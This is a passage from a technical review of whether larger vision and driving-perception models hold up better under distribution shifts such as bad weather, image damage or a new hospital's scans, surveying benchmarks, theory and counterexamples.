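share kept ≈ 1 − c / (mAP on clean images)

If c, the loss, is 18 points, a detector that scores 36.3 on clean images keeps about 50% of its score, and one that scores 41.3 keeps about 56%. The stronger backbones therefore keep a larger share of their score, even though they lose just as many points. The loss is constant only within a given dataset. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, the ResNet-50 version lost 24 points and kept only a third of its score.

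Better heads did not have the same effect. Cascade Mask R-CNN and the Faster R-CNN with the largest backbone have almost the same score on clean images, but the Faster R-CNN scores 2.7 points higher on damaged images. Because their clean scores nearly match, this comparison is better evidence for extra robustness than the rising share. It also suggests that where the extra parameters go matters, since the cascade's chain of heads adds parameters too.

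Mao and colleagues found a similar difference between backbones and heads on real images that included bad weather, paintings and cartoons. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 in Faster R-CNN raised its COCO score by 2.0 points, to 39.4, and its score on these images by 2.7 points, to 19.1. Effective robustness rose from −0.41 to +1.37. The same replacement in another detector, RetinaNet, raised effective robustness from +0.18 to +1.71.

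These figures depend on a rough trend line, in which each point of COCO mAP predicts 0.45 points of OOD mAP. But even if each COCO point predicted a full OOD point, as the fixed penalty implies, the larger backbone, ResNet-101, would still do 0.7 points better than expected in Faster R-CNN and 0.4 points better in RetinaNet.

The images of rain, snow and fog are the most relevant to driving. On these, ResNet-101 raised Faster R-CNN's score from 25.1 to 30.3 and RetinaNet's from 25.9 to 30.2. On sketches, both detectors gained only about a point. Changing other parts of Faster R-CNN helped little. The best alternative head had an effective robustness of +0.62. The best alternative neck, the part that combines features from several levels of the backbone, reached only −0.13, and another neck lowered effective robustness to −2.00.

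Two other changes that Mao and colleagues tested improved Faster R-CNN's OOD score more than a larger ResNet did. Replacing ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2, a transformer backbone with about as many parameters, raised the score by 8.5 points to 24.9, while moving to ResNet-101 raised it by 2.7. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the styles of artworks, a technique Michaelis and colleagues had proposed, raised the ResNet-50 version's score to 20.4, also above the ResNet-101 version's score with ordinary training.

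EVA, a detector built on a vision model with around a billion parameters, tops the ranking by Mao and colleagues, but they suspect that extra training data explains most of the recent progress. Among detectors without extra data, ViTDet-H had the highest effective robustness, at about 7.9. Its backbone is a very large vision transformer, which fits the idea that size helps, although ViTDet-H also differs from the older detectors in design.

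### Driving models

Bird's-eye-view models use images from the cameras around a car to locate objects on a map of the road seen from above. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a robustness test for these models, and its follow-up, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), extended the test to 33 models.

The test applies eight kinds of damage, at three severities, to images from a driving dataset called nuScenes. Six are snow, fog, darkness, excess brightness, motion blur and reduced colour. In the other two, whole cameras fail or individual frames go missing. Each model's score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, direction and speed. Xie and colleagues use these scores to calculate a corruption error, on which a detector called DETR3D scores 100. They also calculate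 what share of its score on undamaged images each model keeps when the images are damaged.

Models with higher scores on clean images had lower corruption error, and the relationship was nearly linear, but they did not consistently keep a larger share of their clean score on corrupted images. Sparse4D scored 54.4 on clean images and DETR3D scored 42.2, but both averaged 29.9 on corrupted images.

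Xie and colleagues do not analyse model size separately, but their results include three pairs of models that differ mainly in size. Two versions of BEVDet give the cleanest comparison because they take images of the same resolution. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with ResNet-101 lowered the corruption error from 115.1 to 113.7 and raised the share kept from 51.8% to 53.1%. The larger versions of BEVFormer and BEVerse also take higher-resolution images. Their corruption errors were 4.4 and 2.9 lower than those of the smaller versions, and the shares they kept were only about one percentage point higher.

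The average share changed little with model size, but individual results changed more, in both directions. In snow, the larger BEVDet kept 21% of its clean score and the smaller one 17%, but in darkness both kept about 29%. The larger BEVerse kept 23% in darkness, against 13% for the smaller one, but only 50% when frames were missing, against 65%. The larger BEVFormer kept slightly less than the smaller one in both snow and darkness, but it still scored higher in both because its clean score was higher.

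As with the other tasks, changes other than size could matter more. When Xie and colleagues started the larger BEVDet's training from the weights of an existing 3D detector, its share rose from 53.1% to 56.4%, even though its clean score fell slightly. Adding a sensor had a far greater effect. In simulated darkness, the score of a model called BEVFusion fell from 41.2 to 10.8 with cameras alone, but only from 71.4 to 67.9 with lidar added. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and does not need daylight. Xie and colleagues left snow and fog out of the lidar tests because both can interfere with the laser.

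Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are much larger than these detectors. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) tested five of them, with roughly 4 to 10 billion parameters, on images with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. On questions about nuScenes scenes, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. Alpamayo-1.5, with 10 billion parameters, fell from 50.0% to 45.1%, and the 4-billion-parameter DriveFusionQA rose slightly, from 35.3% to 36.4%. The larger models did not consistently hold up better, but the study cannot isolate the effect of size because the five models come from different families.

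None of the four kinds of image damage changed any model's accuracy by much on questions from French driving-theory tests. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving? (2025)* reports that many vision-language models show no clear drop in accuracy even with no image at all, perhaps because they give common answers such as "going ahead". People did noticeably worse when the images were damaged. A small accuracy drop in a vision-language model can therefore mean that the model was making little use of the image, rather than that it is robust.

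These models' confidence was also unreliable. Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 49.5 points on the clean nuScenes images and 63.4 under glare. Mammen and colleagues used a different task from Naganuma and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they are no reason to expect a model with billions of parameters to be well calibrated just because it is large.

### Which measures improve with size?

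The table compares smaller and larger versions of the same models, including the YOLOv8 pair tested in real snow. All scores are out of 100, but they measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Smaller → larger model | Unseen inputs | OOD score | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-3 small → huge | Generated shifts at full strength | 77 → 81 | 15 → 11 | 84% → 88% |
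| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 → ResNet-101 | Artificial damage | 18.2 → 20.9 | 18.1 → 17.6 | 50% → 54% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 → ResNet-101 | Real weather and art styles | 16.4 → 19.1 | 21.0 → 20.3 | 44% → 48% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 → ResNet-101 | Damaged driving images | 19.5 → 20.6 | 18.2 → 18.2 | 52% → 53% |
| BEVFormer small → base | Damaged driving images | 28.3 → 31.3 | 19.6 → 20.5 | 59% → 60% |
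| BEVerse tiny → small | Damaged driving images | 22.7 → 24.5 | 24.0 → 25.0 | 49% → 50% |
| YOLOv8n → YOLOv8m, people found | Real snow | 39 → 48 | 4 → 6 | 91% → 89% |

The larger model has the higher OOD score in every row, although the gain is only 1 to 3 points in the driving models. It loses clearly fewer points than the smaller model in the DeiT-3 pair, about as many in the Faster R-CNN and BEVDet pairs, and more in the other three. The larger model usually keeps a larger share of its score, but the difference is only about one percentage point in the driving models, and in the YOLOv8 pair it keeps a smaller share.

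Naganuma and colleagues found that the larger classifiers they tested were better calibrated on unseen images. The evidence on effective robustness is mixed. Mao and colleagues tested two detectors with both a smaller and a larger ResNet backbone, and effective robustness was higher with the larger backbone in each. But Dünkel and colleagues found that size did not help DeiT-3 after they corrected for in-distribution accuracy.

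## Why might a larger model generalise better?

The oldest mathematical guarantees for shifted data get weaker as a model gets larger, yet larger networks usually score higher on unseen inputs. Researchers have since proved that size can help, but only for models far simpler than a pedestrian detector. The reason size helps matters when choosing where to run a model. If a large network does better because it averages out errors in its training labels, cleaner labels might give a small network the same benefit. If it does better because it has the capacity to learn rare cases, the gain depends on which rare cases are in the training data.

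### What a classical bound can predict

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, writes out a typical guarantee for a classifier trained on n examples and used on shifted data. With high probability,

OOD error ≤ E_best + 2C√(V/n) + 2D_rule + 2D_input

E_best is the lowest OOD error that any classifier of the same kind could reach, and C is a constant. V is the VC dimension, which measures capacity as the largest number of points that classifiers of this kind can label in every possible way. D_rule measures how much the correct labels for given inputs have changed. D_input measures how much the distribution of inputs has changed, from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

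A larger model can lower E_best, but it also raises V. If V is 25 million, n is 1 million and C is 1, the second term is 2 × √25, or 10. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is correct but useless. Quadrupling V raises the term to 20, which loosens the bound but does not mean the model makes more errors. The last term is also too large by itself. Clear and snowy images barely overlap as patterns of pixels, so D_input is close to 1 and the term is close to 2.

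Bounds based on the distance between distributions also don't account for the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out that such bounds can make OOD accuracy predictable only if they force it to be close to in-distribution accuracy. On real data, OOD accuracy is often much lower but still predictable.

More recent theoretical work calculates the error for one kind of model under one kind of shift, rather than for every distribution. The results below are therefore more informative than the classical bounds but apply much more narrowly. Some assumption about the shift is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, stresses that OOD generalisation is possible only if something links the training conditions to those in use.

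### Lower variance

Suppose an engineer trains the same network many times, each time on a new sample of data and from new random starting weights. For a given input, the bias is the difference between the average prediction and the correct answer, and the variance is the scatter of the predictions around their average. For squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance

If the correct answer is 10 and two training runs predict 7 and 9, the average prediction is 8. The squared bias is 4, the variance is 1, and the average squared error is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5.

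In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured bias and variance in modern networks and found that both can fall as the number of parameters grows. Textbooks used to teach that a larger model has lower bias but higher variance, so that beyond some size it gets worse.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved a version of this for shifted inputs. Their model is a network with one hidden layer, of which only the output weights are trained:

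1. Multiply the input by a matrix of random numbers that never changes.
2. Apply a simple nonlinear function to each result. Each output is one random feature.
3. Fit one weight per feature to the training labels, with an optional penalty on large weights.

Model size here is the number of features. When it equals the number of training examples, the model reaches the interpolation threshold, where it has just enough features to fit every training label exactly, including any errors. Essentially only one exact fit exists at that point, and it may need extreme weights that change a lot from one training set to the next, so the variance rises sharply. With more features, many exact fits exist, the method selects the one with the smallest weights, and the variance falls again.

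Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction and that the labels follow a linear rule plus noise. The shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction but not the rule. A shift is hard if it moves variation into directions in which the training inputs hardly varied. Such a shift increases the error of ordinary linear regression, which is proportional to the average of r/λ over all directions, where λ and r are the variances of the training and test inputs in a direction. For example, if there are two directions with training variances of 1.8 and 0.2, the average is 1 without a shift. If the test inputs have the two variances swapped, the average is (0.2/1.8 + 1.8/0.2) / 2, or about 4.6, although the total variance is the same.

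For random features, Tripuraneni and colleagues proved four results about adding more of them:

- The bias never rises.
- Past the interpolation threshold, the variance never rises.
- Past the threshold, the gap between the error under a hard shift and the error without it never widens.
- Past the threshold, the two errors lie on a straight line as the number of features changes.

The results on bias and on the gap hold if the training and test inputs have the same overall scale, which normal preprocessing usually ensures. The three results for models past the threshold assume no penalty on large weights.

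The gap narrows because the errors lie on a straight line. If the shifted error is E₀ + s × (unshifted error), the gap is E₀ + (s − 1) × (unshifted error), and s is at least 1 for a hard shift. With s = 2 and E₀ = 0.1, lowering the unshifted error from 0.2 to 0.1 narrows the gap from 0.3 to 0.2. The training data stay the same, so the improvement comes from size itself. But a larger model stays on the line, as real classifiers of different sizes often do, so it has no effective robustness.

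The formulas are exact only in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, training examples and features grow towards infinity together, although simulations with 512 input dimensions matched them well. In that limit, the model can learn only linear rules. It also doesn't learn its features, whereas a detector's training shapes every layer of its backbone.

When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the penalty on large weights to suit unshifted data, adding features could also raise the error under a hard shift over part of the range. The rise disappeared when they tuned on shifted data, but an engineer without labelled snow images cannot do that. For very large models, the two ways of tuning gave the same penalty.

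There has been little follow-up. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas for random features under covariate shift when the output weights are trained gradually. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, found only two earlier articles on random-feature regression out of distribution. It argues that changes in the rule linking inputs to labels matter at least as much as changes in the inputs. Driving may involve both. A plain white patch is probably empty in a clear-weather image but may hide a pedestrian in a blizzard, and the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues does not cover that kind of change in the rule.

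Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured how bias and variance change with network size. They trained six copies of ResNet-34 at each width, from an eighth to four times the normal width, with each copy trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Bias and variance were both higher on images with fog, blur and other damage than on clean images, but most of the extra error was bias. Deeper networks had lower bias and slightly higher variance on both clean and damaged images.

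Lower variance can therefore explain only a small part of larger networks' advantage in this experiment. Bias also falls in random-feature regression, but only because more random features can better represent a linear rule. That does not explain why a deep network's average answer for a foggy photograph should improve with size.

### Averaging out memorised noise

A network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new in-distribution inputs. Researchers call this benign overfitting. It can happen when the inputs vary a lot in a few major directions and a little in a very large number of minor ones. Each training example has its own pattern in the minor directions, nearly perpendicular to those of the other examples, and the model uses these patterns to store the label errors. A new input from the same source barely overlaps with any of these patterns,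 so the stored errors hardly affect its prediction.

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied what a shift does to this arrangement. They again used random features, with a more general rule for the labels. The shift adds a random disturbance to each input, comparable in size to the input itself and independent of it. The correct rule does not change. The disturbed input overlaps more with the stored errors, so they start to affect predictions. As the training set grows, the excess in-distribution loss (the loss beyond that of the best model of this kind) goes to zero, but the excess OOD loss does not. It satisfies

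excess OOD loss ≥ C × σ² × τ × (p/m + q)

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, τ the strength of the shift, p the number of input dimensions, m the number of features and q the share of the inputs' variance in the minor directions. Widening the model shrinks p/m, because spreading the stored patterns over more features makes them closer to perpendicular. It doesn't change q. If q is close to 1, the bracket falls from 2 at m = p to 1.25 at m = 4p, and never goes below 1.

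Hao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that contains p/m and terms that extra width cannot remove, such as one for how steeply the correct answer changes with the input. Both bounds fall as the model widens, but their constants differ, so they do not give the exact size of the improvement. In both, the p/m term is multiplied by the label noise, so a manufacturer with very clean labels would have less to gain from extra width.

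Averaging several models has a similar effect. Each model has its own random features, so the stored noise causes different errors in each, and averaging partly cancels them. The proportional improvement from averaging K models has a lower bound that contains the factor (1 − 1/K), which is 0.5 for two models and 0.9 for ten. The bound also contains p/m, so the guaranteed benefit shrinks as the individual models get wider. In simulations with 40 training examples and 40 input dimensions, widening and averaging both lowered OOD loss, but averaging added almost nothing once the models were wide enough.

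This works only if the disturbance is independent of the input. An attacker who designs a disturbance for each image can aim it at the stored errors. In earlier theoretical work, two of the same researchers found that this makes over-parameterised models more vulnerable, so the result does not apply to deliberately altered road signs.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable result in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, which allows almost any change in how the inputs vary. Overfitting remains harmless if the directions with little variation in the training data have no more variation in the shifted data. Headlight glare might break this condition, since it might vary little in daytime footage but a lot at night. The error can then shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times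 as much data.

Tang and colleagues proved that, in the difficult cases, discarding the minor directions before fitting the model makes the error shrink as 1/n, provided the useful information lies mostly in the major directions. This method, which works better in those cases, in effect uses a smaller model. This result and the work of Hao and colleagues suggest that the benefit of extra capacity depends on the direction of the shift as well as its strength.

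In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an average of four trained ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed equally well on CIFAR-10 and on a re-collected version of it. They measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the re-collected version.

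We would expect this if a large network worked like an average of smaller ones, but it is not strong evidence that it does. The improvements were about as similar as those of any two equally good ensembles or single networks, perhaps because all of them have the most room to improve on the images that the small network gets wrong.

Abe and colleagues also found that averaged networks follow the same line between in-distribution and OOD accuracy as single ones, even when the average combines different architectures. Averaging also cannot reduce bias, which is by definition the error left after averaging over all possible training runs. According to *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), OOD bias includes errors from a changed relationship between inputs and labels, and errors on inputs outside the range of the training data. If most of the extra error under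 a shift is bias, as Yang and colleagues found, averaging can reduce only the smaller part of it.

### Room for rare cases

Large networks may also have spare capacity for features that help only with unusual inputs. A small network has to use its parameters for common inputs, such as people in summer clothes on dry roads, while a large one could also learn what a person looks like under an umbrella. The idea comes from experiments in which researchers removed weights from trained networks and found that performance worsened mostly on unusual examples. It remains a hypothesis, because what a trained network loses when it is shrunk may differ from what a small network would fail to learn.

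*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a small network trained on data with a long tail of rare examples. It proves that adding more long-tailed data improves test accuracy, which helps explain an earlier experimental finding that networks need such data to get close to their best performance. Fitting unusual examples can therefore be useful, even when they look like noise. However, the result is about which examples are in the training data, and does not show that a larger network makes better use of them under a distribution shift.

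If the hypothesis is right, larger networks should gain most when the training data are varied. This agrees with Djolonga and colleagues' finding that the benefit of a larger ResNet generally grew with the amount of training data. Under the hypothesis, a few snowy images among a million clear ones might be enough for a large detector but too few for a small one. If there are no snowy images, the large detector can't use its spare capacity to store anything about snow.

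Discarding part of the common group can lower the error on a rare one, an observation that the 2025 theory also explains. A manufacturer could try this with its clear-weather images before paying for a larger model. It may get some of the same benefit for less money, though it might lose some accuracy on ordinary days.

### Why accuracy often transfers along a line

The simplified mathematical model that Miller and colleagues proposed for the straight-line trend leaves size out altogether. There are two classes, and the inputs of each form a round cloud of points in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, moves them by an amount β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights θ, and picks a class by its sign. Writing ‖θ‖ for the length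 of θ, its accuracy before the shift satisfies

probit(A_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

and after the shift,

probit(A_OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(A_ID) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The fraction θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is therefore typically about 1/√d, which is 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions, and the last term nearly vanishes. Every linear classifier then lies close to one line with slope α/γ, regardless of how it reached its accuracy. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 84% drops to 76%, and one of 97.7% drops to 92%.

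The line breaks if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Suppose the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as described by a covariance matrix Σ, and the shift adds noise of variance v equally in all directions. Then

probit(A_ID) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)

probit(A_OOD) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + v‖θ‖²)

Two classifiers can have the same in-distribution accuracy but weights of different lengths. For example, when θ·μ, θᵀΣθ and v are all 1, in-distribution accuracy is 84%, but OOD accuracy is 76% if ‖θ‖² is 1 and 63% if it is 8. Penalising large weights therefore gives effective robustness to this shift. A larger model would also have it if its training happened to produce shorter weights, but the Gaussian model doesn't imply that it would.

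Miller and colleagues tested whether covariance matters on CIFAR-10. The accuracies fitted a line poorly, with an R² of 0.44, when they added noise of equal strength in all directions to the test images, but R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images. This is good evidence that the shape of a shift matters, but it does not explain why artificial fog, which was not designed to match the images' covariance, also gives a close fit.

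The proof covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour and random-feature models also followed the predicted line in simulations of the same set-up. That line passes through 50% accuracy on both axes, whereas the ImageNet line that Baek and colleagues fitted runs below that point, so the two-class model does not reproduce every feature of real trends.

A model might get above the line through extra training data, which may carry information about the direction of the shift, so that θ is no longer independent of Δ. Miller and colleagues suggest this is one reason pre-training on ImageNet changed the trend for wildlife cameras, since ImageNet shows animals and scenes from more viewpoints. If so, the advantage comes from the data, and a small pre-trained model could have it too.

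### Tolerating a change of task

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, link size to robustness more directly, for a simplified transformer with linear self-attention. It performs in-context learning, which means that it receives N worked examples of a task in its input and predicts the next answer without changing its parameters. Each task is a linear rule, and the shift changes which rules come up. Zhang and colleagues consider the worst possible change within a distance ρ of the expected distribution of tasks, and they derive

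worst-case error ≤ normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

Here d is the number of input dimensions and m is the size of each attention head, which stands in for capacity. Quadrupling m halves the second term, so the model can tolerate twice the shift for the same increase in that term. The tolerable shift therefore grows with the square root of m.

That growth cannot continue indefinitely with a fixed number of examples, because the third term does not shrink as m increases. The paper sets C₂ to 1/2, so with N = 16 and an allowed increase in error of 0.5, the third term alone reaches that limit when ρ is 2, however large the model is.

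A more basic weakness is that the benefit of capacity is largely assumed. Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean 4, so the remaining doubt is about the assumptions. The trained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and neither that formula nor the accompanying limit on its sensitivity contains m. The bound's factor √(d/m) comes from a separate assumption that larger models are less sensitive to changes of task. The paper's synthetic experiments gave an exponent of 0.453, close to the expected 0.5.

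Tests on real models gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 pre-trained language models, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, a few labelled examples of a classification task and flipped some of the labels. A model's safe radius was the largest share of flipped labels at which its accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, the safe radius of Qwen2.5 models rose with size, from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. But with four examples, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion model (0.60) than for the 7-billion one (0.57). In the Cerebras-GPT family, it fell from 0.30 at 590 million parameters to 0.20 at 1.3 billion.

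Zhang and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to depth, since the 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers and the 7-billion-parameter model has 28. The Cerebras result points the other way, because the larger model there is also deeper.

Accuracy with correct labels correlated with the safe radius at 0.90, partly because the definition gives no safe radius to a model that scores below 70% with correct labels. A safe radius of 0.60 also fits this theory poorly, because the model kept answering correctly when most of its examples were wrong, so it was probably relying more on its pre-training than on the examples. Flipping labels is only a rough stand-in for a change of task, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and it is even less like adding snow to a camera image.

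## When does a larger model do no better, or do worse?

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so some of a large model's advantage may come from its data rather than its size. On some distribution shifts, larger models do no better than smaller ones, and on a few they do worse.

### Have large models already seen the test images?

A fog test measures OOD accuracy only if the model has not trained on foggy images. That was a reasonable assumption for Hendrycks and Dietterich's damaged images, which they designed for classifiers trained on ImageNet. But many newer models train on huge collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one of these collections, LAION, and easily found images with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as those in the older test. A model trained on LAION may therefore score well because its training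 data included similar damage.

Li, Klein and colleagues built a new test from six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave about 131,000 test images. The new test is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between sets of images, compared with about 40 for the older test.

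Across 58 models, average accuracy on the older test stayed near or above 60% as the damage grew stronger, but on the new test it was much lower and fell more steeply. The table gives the accuracy of one very large vision transformer, trained on LAION, before and after extra training on 336,000 images with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Effect on the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
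| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as bent vertical segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the object with squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
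| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88% with no change in model size. The largest DeiT-3, nearly 30 times the size of the smallest, scored only 4 points higher than it under the strongest generated shifts, although that was a different and easier test. Familiarity with a distortion can improve accuracy more than a large increase in model size.

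The best models can cope with some kinds of image distortion that they were probably never trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues showed 19 people distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and asked them to choose among 16 classes. The best models did far better than the best person on the sticker, shape and checkerboard distortions, and about as well on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Only a few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on unfamiliar distortions.

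The 58 models do not classify images the way people do. On a scale where 1 means that a person and a model make their mistakes on the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the models scored between 0 and 0.4. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models use many cues, including the background. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and training data.

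Experiments with CLIP models, which are trained on captioned web images, give another reason to doubt that familiarity is the whole explanation. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. CLIP models trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy on unseen inputs, and still did far better on them than ImageNet classifiers that matched them on familiar images.

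This rules out close matches to the test images as the main cause, but the breadth of the data could still be responsible. A dataset can still contain thousands of sketches after every image that closely resembles a test sketch is removed. A carmaker would benefit from a model trained on images of snow, but a small model may be able to learn from the same data.

### Robustness that levels off

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared two ordinary ResNets with twelve models pre-trained on microscope images of tissue, which had from about 80 million to over a billion parameters. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained one extra layer on top to recognise diseased tissue. Then they altered the test images in eleven ways, including noise, blur and changes of stain. For each kind of change, they searched for the most damaging version within a set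 limit, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary bad scan would produce.

The robustness score is the model's average AUC as the limit is gradually relaxed. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen tumour image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score's correlation with the number of parameters was only 0.15 to 0.55. Robustness improved up to roughly 300 to 600 million parameters and then levelled off, and the billion-parameter models sometimes did slightly worse.

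Yajnik and colleagues also grouped similar-looking images and tested each model on a group that the extra layer had not been trained on. The correlation between size and AUC was 0.22, which could be due to chance (p = 0.096). Switching to this test lowered AUC by about 0.07 on average for some of the larger and mid-sized models, and by up to 0.36 for some smaller models and ResNets.

They conclude that training data and design matter more than parameter count. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the models differ in all three at once, and the differences in data and design could hide a real benefit of size. A correlation of 0.55 is also not negligible. If the levelling-off holds for driving, however, it would favour running the model on board, since a model with a few hundred million parameters is much easier to fit in a car than one with billions.

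### Changing size and data separately

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) varied model size and pre-training data one at a time, using text instead of images. It tested the effect of size with five versions of BERT, a language model, that had between 2 and 24 layers. For data, it used copies of a similar model, RoBERTa, pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

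They fine-tuned each model on subsets of the task data of different sizes, from a few examples to the full set. This gave a curve of OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for each model, so they could compare the models' effective robustness. The table shows the average results across the OOD test sets for each task.

| Change | Judging whether a review is positive | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Answering questions about a passage |
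|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | More robust | Little change | Little change |
| More pre-training data | More robust | More robust | Little change |

Extra data therefore helped on two tasks and extra size on one. In one exception to the averages, larger models trained on single sentences from film reviews and tested on whole reviews had lower effective robustness than smaller ones. They were better at judging sentences but no better at judging longer texts, which the training data had not taught any of the models to handle.

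Djolonga and colleagues found that, with the data held fixed, a larger image network had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. But it may also have been more accurate on familiar images, so the gain may not be specific to unfamiliar ones.

Pre-training data can move a model off the line linking in-distribution and OOD accuracy, which size usually does not do. Miller and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models first trained on ImageNet. Pre-training raised both accuracies on every task they compared. On the re-collected CIFAR-10 images and the satellite images, the pre-trained models were further along the usual line, but on photographs from wildlife cameras they followed a different one. This may be because the variety of viewpoints in ImageNet helps with a wildlife camera in a new position but helps less with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

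Fine-tuning can also reduce a pre-trained model's robustness. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on the CIFAR-10 classes without fine-tuning, and the gap between their accuracy on the original and re-collected images was smaller than the usual line predicts. Fine-tuning such models on CIFAR-10 put them back on the line. A carmaker that fine-tunes a broadly trained model on its own sunny footage may therefore gain accuracy on sunny days but lose some of the model's extra robustness.

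### The same accuracy, but very different results at a new hospital

On some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict its OOD accuracy. In Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether tissue images from breast cancer patients contain tumour. The training images come from three hospitals, and the OOD test images come from another that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task from scratch. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 95%.

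The spread in OOD accuracy remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random starting weights alone did not explain it. Pre-training on ImageNet did not make OOD accuracy any more predictable. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

Part of the problem may be that images from one slide look alike, so a test set with thousands of images contains far fewer independent examples. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy became more erratic, especially when the repetition was in the test set. Driving footage has a similar weakness. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an hour of snow from one street provides less evidence about a detector than you would expect from the number of frames.

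Ordinary test accuracy is almost no help in choosing among these models, and picking the largest does not help either. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers on the same Camelyon17 images, and the larger ones did no better on images from a hospital not seen in training.

### Shortcuts

A model can fail at a new hospital because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not everywhere else. For example, if the marks left by one hospital's staining method happen to be more common on tumour images, a network can use them to detect tumours, but this stops working on slides from a laboratory that stains differently.

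Waterbirds, a dataset made to study this problem, has photographs of land birds, mostly in front of land, and water birds, mostly in front of water. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 training photographs. One classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the bird's shape, which it judges correctly 90% of the time.

| Test photographs (illustrative) | Uses the background | Uses the bird's shape |
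|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as in training | 95% | 90% |
| Half the birds in front of the other background | 50% | 90% |
| Only birds in front of the other background | 0% | 90% |

The background classifier looks better on the ordinary test. A pedestrian detector could make a similar mistake by relying on kerbs and zebra crossings, which disappear under snow.

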